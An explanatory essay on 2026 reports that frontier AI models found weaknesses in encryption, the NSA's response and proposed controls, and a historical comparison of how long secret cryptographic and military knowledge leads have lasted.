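The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature method and a candidate in a NIST contest for new *post-quantum* standards, which are public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points, as GCHQ's abandoned Soliloquy did. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice (a way of moving the grid so that every point lands on another point), but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Mythos found one, which two rounds of expert review over two years had missed. For the small version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected number of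 steps needed to recover a private key from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

The second attack was on a weakened version of AES, the block cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that is now the most widely used of its kind. With a 128-bit key, AES has ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. The attacker needs 2^105 chosen messages, which a machine encrypting a billion messages a second would take more than a million billion years to produce. The attack improves on an older one that stores partial results in a huge table and looks up each guess. At one stage, the older attack has to try 256 values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a label that is the same for all 256, so one look-up replaces 256. The labels take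 longer to compute, but with some other savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

Each attack cost about $100,000 in model use. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert. In the first runs of the AES project, the model stopped and reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it several times to keep looking for something worth publishing, and three days later it had produced the main idea. Two people then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

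Mythos also found a way to recover keys from 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack on those 13 rounds took 2^86 steps. Other models could also do such work. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic and academics from four universities had tested five models on a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, released on July 20. The models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier ciphers, and between six and twelve of the harder ones at full strength.

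By the end of July, anyone who had read these results knew that AI models could find new mathematical weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier, models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Anthropic had no strong reason to hide the attacks, because nobody was using HAWK and the AES result did not affect the full cipher. It told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies of its work with the US government and then published everything. Wetmore (2026) reported on August 3, in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, that the designers had withdrawn HAWK from the contest. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately, and said that academia, government and industry would have to answer that together.

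### Private reports and research pauses

The next discoveries stayed private until December 6, when VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the leading AI companies had been talking to the Trump administration about encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei did not identify his sources.

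Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the dates of its discoveries. In its July post, Anthropic called the HAWK and AES attacks "the strongest attacks we have found to date". That would have been untrue if it had already found a serious weakness in encryption that people were using, so it probably made the later discovery after July 28. The summer conversations may have started with HAWK and AES. No similar clue exists for OpenAI.

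The discovery also probably came before mid-October, when Anthropic reportedly stopped this kind of work. The most detailed account is a Reuters story of December 6, which Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that the company had lost nearly two months as a result. Google's work had effectively stopped in November.

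Other accounts differ on the details. According to a New York Times story summarized by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, which would be tight supervision rather than a complete stop. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, placed the order just before the NSA's public warning in December but also wrote that Anthropic stopped in October, so Reuters' dates seem more reliable.

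None of the pauses was public at the time. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information was the first to report OpenAI's pause, in the week of the NSA's warning, and Reuters was the first to report Google's.

Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption depended on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. On November 28, the mathematician John D. Cook described speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that cryptography was "conspicuously missing" from the areas of mathematics in which AI had recently helped to prove new results.

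Cook himself was not convinced, arguing that proving something mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, does not break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, which he thought took more creativity. This was weak reassurance, because both of Anthropic's July attacks had contained new ideas. The results might have been missing because the companies were hiding discoveries or had stopped looking for them. If Reuters is right, both were true by late November.

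### Six days of announcements

On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices that was unrelated to the secret discoveries. Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, described the main result as a theoretical quantum attack on the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that unreleased versions of Claude had found the attack. An independent panel of cryptographers noted that the attack would take far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

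Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to those standards. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduced part of the agency's press release, which began with the statement that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about new findings that weakened some of the encryption in use. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explained that "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms.

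On the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices issued a calmer statement, in which they said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei reported that the NSA had gone public sooner than even the companies expected.

The timing of the NSA's advice confused people because it seemed to be a reaction to Anthropic's lattice research, yet the agency was sending people toward the very methods that the research had weakened. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was also surprised. He would have expected post-quantum methods to be more exposed to AI cryptanalysis because they are newer and cryptographers have studied them less. A commenter on Slashdot noticed the same mismatch and concluded that one of the AI companies had probably found "something much, much bigger". The companies did have another discovery, though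 nobody outside them can yet judge its size.

On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, cleared up some of the confusion. He told journalists that the new discovery concerned other algorithms, ones "currently in use", and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. Martin quoted him as saying, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security and did not think criminals could exploit it.

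On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement, the only first-hand account so far. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they were not programming mistakes. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They confirmed that the NSA's warning referred to these discoveries, but would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

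They also said they were moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, since the change will be expensive and they did not have to announce it.

### Reading the NSA's list

Within a day of the NSA's warning, cryptographers suspected that the companies had found a weakness in *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which serves much the same purposes as RSA and the original Diffie–Hellman exchange but uses shorter keys.

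Elliptic-curve key exchange follows the same steps as Diffie–Hellman, except that each side multiplies a public point *P* on a curve by its secret number instead of raising a number to a secret power. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret number *a* from *aP*. For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published method on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, so such a curve gives roughly the same protection as 3,072-bit RSA.

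Websites use these curves to set up encrypted connections, software companies use them to sign updates, and bitcoin owners use them to authorize payments. Someone who could recover the private keys could read recorded traffic whose keys depended only on these curves, pass off malicious software as genuine, or spend other people's bitcoin. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value in the days after the warning, according to Wheatley.

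Along with its press release, the NSA published guidance that told operators to record which algorithms their systems used and to look especially for unapproved ones. It gave examples. Schneier quoted a reading of them by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who noticed how many had something to do with 256-bit curves:

| Example in the guidance | What it covers | What Valsorda made of it |
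|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 | Mainly P-256, a very common 256-bit curve | The NSA was excluding P-256 without naming it |
| EdDSA | A signature method, usually on the 256-bit curve Ed25519 | A second common 256-bit curve under suspicion |
| Pairing-based cryptography | More specialized methods, mostly of about the same size | Another hint that the problem was with 256-bit curves |
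| DSA and deprecated Diffie–Hellman groups | Older methods that use powers modulo a prime | Little information, since they have nearly vanished from the internet |

RSA was not among the examples. Larger curves remained acceptable for the time being, which also fits the theory. Breaking a 384-bit curve takes about 2^192 steps with known methods, so a discovery that made 256-bit curves uncomfortably weak could still leave 384-bit curves far too hard to break.

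Valsorda saw another clue in the NSA's new acceptance of a key exchange that combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method. The NSA had previously recommended against such *hybrids*, in which an attacker has to break both methods. He thought the agency was in a hurry and accepted this hybrid because it was already the most widely available post-quantum option. Schneier later said that a source he considered reliable had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details.

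Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out a more ordinary explanation. The NSA had not said that any of these algorithms was broken or weakened, and its current rules do not approve any of them for national security systems. Someone asked for examples of unapproved algorithms might have written much the same list without knowing about any discovery, so the list alone is weak evidence. The change on hybrids is better evidence because it was new, but a general wish to speed up the transition could also explain it.

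A weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves is the most likely explanation, given the clues and what Schneier's source said. It fits the official statements, which concern widely used mathematics that the post-quantum standards do not rely on. According to Faisal, the Financial Times also reported that the secret discoveries had prompted the warning and that nobody had broken RSA with its common 2,048-bit keys. But no company or government has confirmed that elliptic curves are involved, and the sources for Schneier and the Financial Times may both have been repeating what others had inferred from the list.

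Even if the theory is right, outsiders don't know how serious the weakness is. Schneier warned that he meant "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. If a discovery cut the work of attacking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100, a computer making a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the discovery cut the work to 2^80, the same computer would need two weeks. Cryptographers would call either one a break. VandeHei reported that the companies plausibly could crack encryption with enough computing power, which suggests something closer to the second case, but his report is a secondhand summary with no numbers.

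The kind of computer an attacker would need also matters. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break elliptic curves. A better quantum method would only make that possible sooner, whereas a method for ordinary computers could be usable now. Whitehouse declined to say which kind of method it was. VandeHei's remark about using enough computing power suggests ordinary computers.

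### Proposed controls

Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering rules for AI companies and had shown them its proposals. People doing sensitive cryptography research in the industry would need US security clearances. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would see any significant discovery first, a stronger version of the voluntary review it arranged with academics in the 1980s.

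Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has usually handled such controls, and the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast the same day that who sees what, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

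The government may already have some control over unreleased models. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines them more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or say whether encryption was the reason, and no official has confirmed his account.

### How long the discoveries stayed secret

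The public learned of Anthropic's discovery on December 2. If Anthropic made it between July 28 and mid-October, it stayed secret for between seven weeks and just over four months. OpenAI's period of secrecy is harder to estimate because the only official date for its discovery is "recent months". Both periods are far shorter than the 20 years for differential cryptanalysis or the 24 to 28 years for GCHQ's main discoveries in public-key cryptography.

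But the comparison favors the companies, because the public has learned only that the weaknesses exist. IBM published its design criteria in 1994, and GCHQ published its whole method in 1997. By that standard, the companies' concealment has not ended.

The knowledge lead over the open field is also unknown, and it may still be growing, since nobody has published a matching result. If the joint statement's "recent months" covers both discoveries, one company led the other by at most a few months, and it may have been only days. That is much shorter than the years open researchers took to match GCHQ.

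Two separate discoveries so close together suggest that any group with a good enough model could find the weaknesses. This inference is uncertain because the companies did not say that they had found the same weakness, and "separately" could still apply if one heard a rumor of the other's success and then knew where to look. Outsiders can't check because the companies are withholding the dates.

The companies' choices about what to publish could also mislead anyone judging AI by its published results. Anthropic released its attacks on HAWK, on weakened AES and on the post-quantum standards, none of which endangered anyone's data at the time. The discoveries it withheld were about encryption that people rely on. Anyone reading the published cryptanalysis between August and November would have underestimated what the companies' models could do, because the most important results were missing.

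### The argument over secrecy

The main reason for secrecy is that defenders need years to replace encryption. In its press release, the NSA singled out devices whose hardware checks digital signatures, because their algorithms may be difficult to update during the devices' lifetime. If the companies published a practical method before most systems had changed, attackers could use it against those that hadn't. Continuing to look for weaknesses also creates more work that could be stolen, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress of its own, according to VandeHei.

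The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption does not protect messages they have already recorded, and keeping a weakness in it secret only delays when they can read them.

Withholding the name of the weak algorithm also hurts the defenders it is meant to help, because operators cannot tell which of their systems to fix first. Valsorda and Schneier could make a good guess from a list of examples, but a hospital or a small software company probably could not. The NSA seems to have chosen a compromise, saying enough to prompt action without saying what was wrong.

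Schneier thought the pause in research would help only "for a few months", until models that anyone can download and run had caught up. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If either figure is roughly right, the pause mainly helps those who can change their systems within months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing theirs by the middle of 2027. Google had earlier set itself a target of 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Most organizations would still be exposed after those few months.

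Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and a founder of the theory of zero-knowledge proofs, argued more generally in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the research should continue because testing encryption makes it stronger. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reported her view that the recent discoveries did not show that current encryption is failing, but did increase the need for adaptable defenses. She co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, so she may have a commercial interest in this view. But the HAWK case supports her, since Anthropic found the flaw before anyone depended on the method, and its designers withdrew it.

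In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the same paragraph, they promised stronger safeguards to keep their models, including the ones they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Reuters took the statement as a hint of tension with the government. The argument against slowing research is compatible with the promise of safeguards if the companies want to keep testing encryption themselves while preventing everyone else from using their models to do it, but that is difficult during a pause.

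Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His objection is stronger against a long ban than against a short delay. It also seems stronger here than for the NSA's older secrets, because two companies had already made such discoveries separately within months.

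Soghoian also objected to the NSA itself, which both breaks encryption and protects it. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," he said. In this case the agency protected encryption by urging people to abandon the weaker methods, as it had when it corrected SHA-0. It had done the opposite with Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA had a right to see every discovery first, it could choose each time whether to disclose it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing about those it kept secret.

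The clearance rule would also heavily affect foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ in large numbers. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. Researchers at the companies were already frustrated that they had stopped studying the older algorithms just when doubts about those algorithms had become serious.

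These objections apply more to the pause and the clearance rule than to keeping the method secret. The companies can withhold an attack while a small group keeps looking for others, which is roughly the arrangement the New York Times described. If the research stops altogether, defenders lose the chance to learn what else is weak and must hope that nobody abroad finds it first.

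## How long the leads lasted and how they ended

Twelve secret discoveries and inventions, from Colossus to the encryption weaknesses of 2026, have dates good enough to compare.

| Case | Knowledge lead | Concealment period | Replication lag | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | About 2 years | About 32 years | 1½ to 2½ years, for an ally | Official release |
| Encryption without a shared secret (Ellis) | Nearly 5 years, or almost 6½ | Almost 28 years | – | Official release |
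| Public-key encryption by factoring (Cocks) | 3 years 4 months | 24 years | – | Official release |
| Public-key encryption by secret powers (Williamson) | 2 years 10 months | Almost 24 years | – | Official release |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | 14 to 16 years | About 20 years | – | Rediscovery, then a designer's article |
| Stealth aircraft | None in the basic theory | 1 to 8 years, depending on the fact | About 29 years | Trade press, official statements, photographs, war |
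| Laser guide stars | About 4 years | About 10 years | Unknown | Official release |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 3 to 4 years | Under a year, for its existence | – | Protective correction |
| Back door in Dual_EC_DRBG | At least 1 year | About 7 years | – | Leak |
| Soliloquy's design | 3 years | 7 years | – | Official release |
| Quantum attack on Soliloquy | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 4 years | – | Official release |
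| Encryption weaknesses of 2026 | Unknown, perhaps still growing | 7 weeks to just over 4 months, for the existence of Anthropic's | – | Protective advice |

Ten of the twelve cases have a measurable knowledge lead. The median lead is about three years, and only Ellis's proof and differential cryptanalysis had leads clearly longer than four. The median concealment period in these ten cases is about fifteen years. Half of the ten come from GCHQ, so these medians describe a few groups of people more than secrecy in general.

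In 1970, the year of Ellis's proof, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, expected secrets to last much less time. It judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that others would more probably learn of it in as little as one. Those others would include a Soviet laboratory, so this estimate is closer to a knowledge lead than to a concealment period. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the task force thought the government could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent.

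### What ended the leads

Nine of the ten measured leads ended when open researchers made the discovery themselves, before anyone in the closed field had described it to them. The exception is the quantum attack on Soliloquy, which GCHQ published while outsiders were still completing their own attack. The definition of a knowledge lead makes independent rediscovery the likely ending, although an agency could have published first.

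By the time a government discloses secret work, its lead has usually ended already. When the British government disclosed its work on public-key cryptography and the Colossus computer, researchers who published openly had moved past both, so the news mattered more to historians than to cryptographers or engineers. The announcement about laser guide stars, however, probably shortened what remained of the military's engineering lead.

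Using a secret technology where others can see it ends the lead only if they can work out the method from what they see. Even wreckage from an F-117 did not give away the method, but the forged signature in the espionage program Flame revealed much of the attack.

None of the ten leads ended with a leak. Snowden's documents confirmed what outsiders already suspected about Dual_EC_DRBG, and the trade press revealed the stealth program without explaining how to build the aircraft.

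A lead can also partly end when an agency advises people to stop using something, because the advice shows that the agency knows of a problem. The correction to SHA-0 and the NSA's warning of December 2026 both revealed that a weakness existed but kept the method secret. Such advice also hints at where to look, so it probably shortens a lead, though nobody can say by how much.

### The secrets that are missing

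All twelve cases are known because their secrecy ended, at least in part. The sample therefore excludes secrets that agencies still keep, which are likely to include the longest-lasting ones.

A small invented example shows the effect. An agency starts two secret projects in each of three years. In each pair, one stays secret for 10 years and the other for 40, so the true average is 25 years. A historian writing in 2026 can find only the projects whose secrecy has ended:

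| Projects started in | Ended by 2026 | Still secret in 2026 | Average of those that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 years, 40 years | None | 25 years |
| 1990 | 10 years | The 40-year project | 10 years |
| 2010 | 10 years | The 40-year project | 10 years |

The historian has four cases, in which the secret lasted an average of 17½ years. She would also conclude that secrets have lasted for much less time since the 1970s, although nothing about the agency has changed.

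Concealment periods in cryptography fall from decades for the discoveries of the 1970s to seven years or less for those since 1993. Some of that fall is probably real, but the known cases include only secrets that have already come out. A secret that began in 2007 and lasts 30 years will not come out until 2037. Knowledge leads have a similar problem, because measuring one requires the dates of both the secret discovery and the open one. If the NSA found a method in 1995 that no outsider has found since, its lead is over 30 years but is missing from any table of known leads.

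Other gaps in the record make secret groups look better than they were. A sixteen-year lead attracts writers, but hardly anyone would write about a six-month one. An agency that spent years on a problem outsiders had already solved would have no reason to publicize it and some reason to keep quiet. GCHQ apparently missed digital signatures, and historians know this only because it released the papers to claim credit for something else.

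These errors run in opposite directions, so the median lead of three years could be too short or too long. A better sample would start from a list that recorded secrets when they began, including the dull ones. Patent secrecy orders are the closest thing to such a list.

### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress authorized the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). At the height of the war, it restricted more than half of the applications in the most sensitive fields, such as radar and cryptography. It lifted nearly all of the orders at once on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

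Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government records. By 1979, the patent office had granted patents on 6,353 of them, and the rest were abandoned or still secret. Of the applications that eventually became patents, 93 percent had done so by 1950 and 99 percent by 1960, but two cryptography inventions did not receive patents until 2000. A historian in 1950 who calculated the average delay from patents already granted would have missed those two.

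The mass release also let Gross measure how secrecy affected later invention. An application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. He compared later citations to secret patents with those to other patents from the same technical class and year, and tested whether the difference depended on the filing date. Patent examiners made most of these citations, so the citations show which inventions were closely related rather than who had read which patents.

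Among inventors outside the government's wartime research program, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. He also found none for the government's research contractors, who could get permission to share their secret work. The missing citations would mainly have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have deprived the field of a few years of follow-up work, but not to have suppressed the inventions permanently.

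The secrets also seem to have been kept. Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. Until 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than the others in the text of other patents or in books, and then their use jumped. Similarly, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions of Du Pont's product catalog, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed, but this difference had disappeared by 1949.

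This is good evidence that a government can keep thousands of inventions quiet for several years, at least in wartime, but weaker evidence that nobody outside made the same inventions. An independent inventor may well choose a different name, as Diffie and Hellman did for what GCHQ called non-secret encryption, and a word search would then miss the invention.

Peacetime secrecy orders are fewer but long-lasting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, more than the 6,149 that the U.S. Congress counted at the end of 1958. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, the patent office issued 674 new orders and rescinded 81. Even if all 81 rescinded orders were among the 674 new ones, at least 88 percent of the new orders were still in force at the end of that period. A study of only the rescinded orders would therefore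 cover a small and unusual minority.

A secrecy order does not prove that the inventor was ahead of anyone. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were a type meant for export control, and only two came from the NSA. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018 had since received patents, the patent office had no record of any.

### How fast secrets leak

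Some writers have tried to calculate how long a secret can last from the number of people who know it. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that large scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. He assumed that each insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, and that one leak is enough. With *N* insiders, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

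L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that had come out:

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

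He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. With the lowest value of *p*, about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years, or 250 people for fifty, before the chance of exposure passes 5 percent.

The headcounts are the weakest part of Grimes's estimate. For PRISM, he counted the whole staff of the NSA, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, *p* would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts, which lower *p*, to be generous to the conspirators. But he also took all three cases from secrets that had come out, which raises *p*. He acknowledged this possible bias but thought it unlikely to matter. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disagreed, because nobody knows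 how many secrets have never come out.

Hagen also doubted that the three cases belong together. Researchers had published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, so that study was hardly a secret in the way PRISM was. He also cited M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed the three were employees who found out and objected, not conspirators, so counting the conspirators doesn't tell us how many people might leak.

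Robbins also found a mathematical error. When Grimes let the number of insiders fall as they died, his formula made the chance that the secret had already come out fall too, which is impossible. The error hardly affects his main results, which cover short periods, and he later corrected the formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Under the original formula, a secret also takes at least three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, even if everyone on Earth knows it, because φ can never exceed 1.

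For the F-117, the model's estimates vary too widely to be of much use. The unit that flew the plane had about 3,500 people by 1990, and the Pentagon denied or ignored the plane's existence for up to seven and a half years. The chance of a leak over that time is about 10 percent with Grimes's lowest *p* and about 99 percent with his highest.

His assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret also fails for GCHQ. Ellis's hints to Diffie in 1982 did not expose its public-key work, which stayed secret for another fifteen years. Hagen points out that an unconfirmed rumor is generally easy to ignore. The model's modest claim that a secret is safer with fewer insiders still stands, and small groups did keep most of the long cryptographic secrets. Those insiders also had less reason to talk than people who had discovered a scandal.

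### How often people make the same discovery

The length of a knowledge lead should depend on how often people make the same discovery independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 percent of projects would be scooped before they were finished.

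*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) had better data. Biologists who work out a protein's structure normally deposit it in a shared databank, in confidence, before they publish. The databank records rival teams that finished the same work without knowing of each other. Clancy reports a rate of 2.9 percent from an earlier version of this research. The rate is far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about one for every 5,000 successful applications.

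As a rough guide, one can treat such a rate as the chance that someone repeats a discovery in any given year:

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance that nobody repeats it in 20 years | Time by which rediscovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 60 percent | 27 years |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 6½ years |
| 20 percent | 1 percent | 3 years |

At the ordinary rate for academic research, a secret discovery would often keep its lead for decades. The measured leads had a median of three years, which corresponds to a rate about eight times higher.

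Important problems attract more people, which explains part of the gap. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found more than one serious effort or workable description for 105 of them. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. His list contains only famous inventions, and he says he often could not tell whether two efforts were independent.

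Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argued that scientific breakthroughs in general are made independently more than once. They looked for influential papers that later researchers cite in place of the same older paper. This is a loose test, since two papers can replace the same older one with different discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows why hand-checking matters. Of 80 highly cited physics papers that software had flagged as possible simultaneous discoveries, only 34 matched an independent discovery. Another 30 were flagged because the same people had published one finding in several papers.

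Secrecy itself may also raise the rate of rediscovery. Scientists usually move on when they read that someone has solved their problem, but they keep working if the solution is secret, as the Illinois astronomers did on laser guide stars. But rediscovery looks faster than it is, because the measurable leads are mostly those that outsiders have already ended.

The longest leads probably occur where outsiders do not see that a problem matters. Clancy thinks discoveries in such areas are the most likely to go unrepeated. His Cold War example had little to do with official secrecy. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation and developed different specialties. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved around 1990, he found that Soviet researchers had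 already worked extensively on similar problems.

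## Whether the precedent carries over to AI companies

The history of codebreaking gives people a reason to suspect that AI companies are hiding large capabilities. Their argument has four steps:

1. Closed groups have held leads of several years that outside experts missed.
2. Certain conditions, such as small teams and heavy penalties for talking, made those leads possible.
3. AI companies now meet enough of these conditions.
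4. So when the public has seen no sign of a capability, that is only weak evidence that nobody has it.

The conclusion is modest. Someone can accept it without believing that any company has any particular secret capability.

### Real leads and exaggerated ones

Long secret leads have existed, but people often exaggerate their length. The measured leads have a median of about three years, and even IBM's lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted at most 16. A popular estimate puts the NSA about thirty years ahead of academic cryptographers. The British government concealed Colossus and Ellis's proof for about that long, so the estimate probably comes from confusing how long a secret was kept with how long its holder was ahead.

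The known cases leave out whatever is still secret, so longer leads are possible, but this doesn't show that they exist. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian Peter Galison compared the open world to "a modest information booth" with its back to a vast classified empire. He may well be right about the quantity of classified material, but quantity is weak evidence of a long lead, since a government can classify an enormous number of plans, intercepts and equipment manuals without being ahead of anyone in mathematics.

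Outsiders also knew more than the argument implies. Critics of DES knew that IBM was withholding its design criteria, and readers of the trade press knew about stealth in 1975. Colossus and GCHQ's public-key work were much closer to complete surprises.

IBM is probably the best precedent for AI companies because it was also a company and kept its secret for about 20 years at the NSA's request. Anthropic and OpenAI are now withholding their encryption findings in consultation with the government, though so far only for months.

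### Seven conditions compared

| Condition | Codebreaking agencies and defense contractors | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | A handful at GCHQ, at least ten developers at IBM, thousands for the F-117 | Many for a model's existence, possibly very few for one discovery |
| Staff movement | Mostly long careers inside the secret world | Frequent moves between rivals |
| Penalties for talking | Prison | Mainly dismissal and lawsuits, sometimes prosecution |
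| Income from disclosure | Little or none | Large, from selling access to models |
| Visible resources | Few for mathematics, an airfield for the F-117 | Huge for training a model, small for one discovery |
| Open field | Small in the 1970s, large by the 1990s | Large, and months behind |
| Kind of secret | Ideas in cryptography, an engineered system in stealth | A trained model, and the ideas and engineering behind it |

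AI companies are clearly worse than the agencies at keeping their people quiet. More than two dozen people told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, including whether to stop releasing the best models or even stop training new ones. It is hard to imagine two dozen GCHQ employees doing that in 1975. But the sources gave the reporter only an outline, without the methods, much as the trade press knew about stealth only in outline.

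The number of people who know about a model is also a poor guide to how many know what it has found. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that companies may share some details about their models with only a select group of employees. A discovery can involve even fewer people. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, for example, needed only occasional guidance from one researcher.

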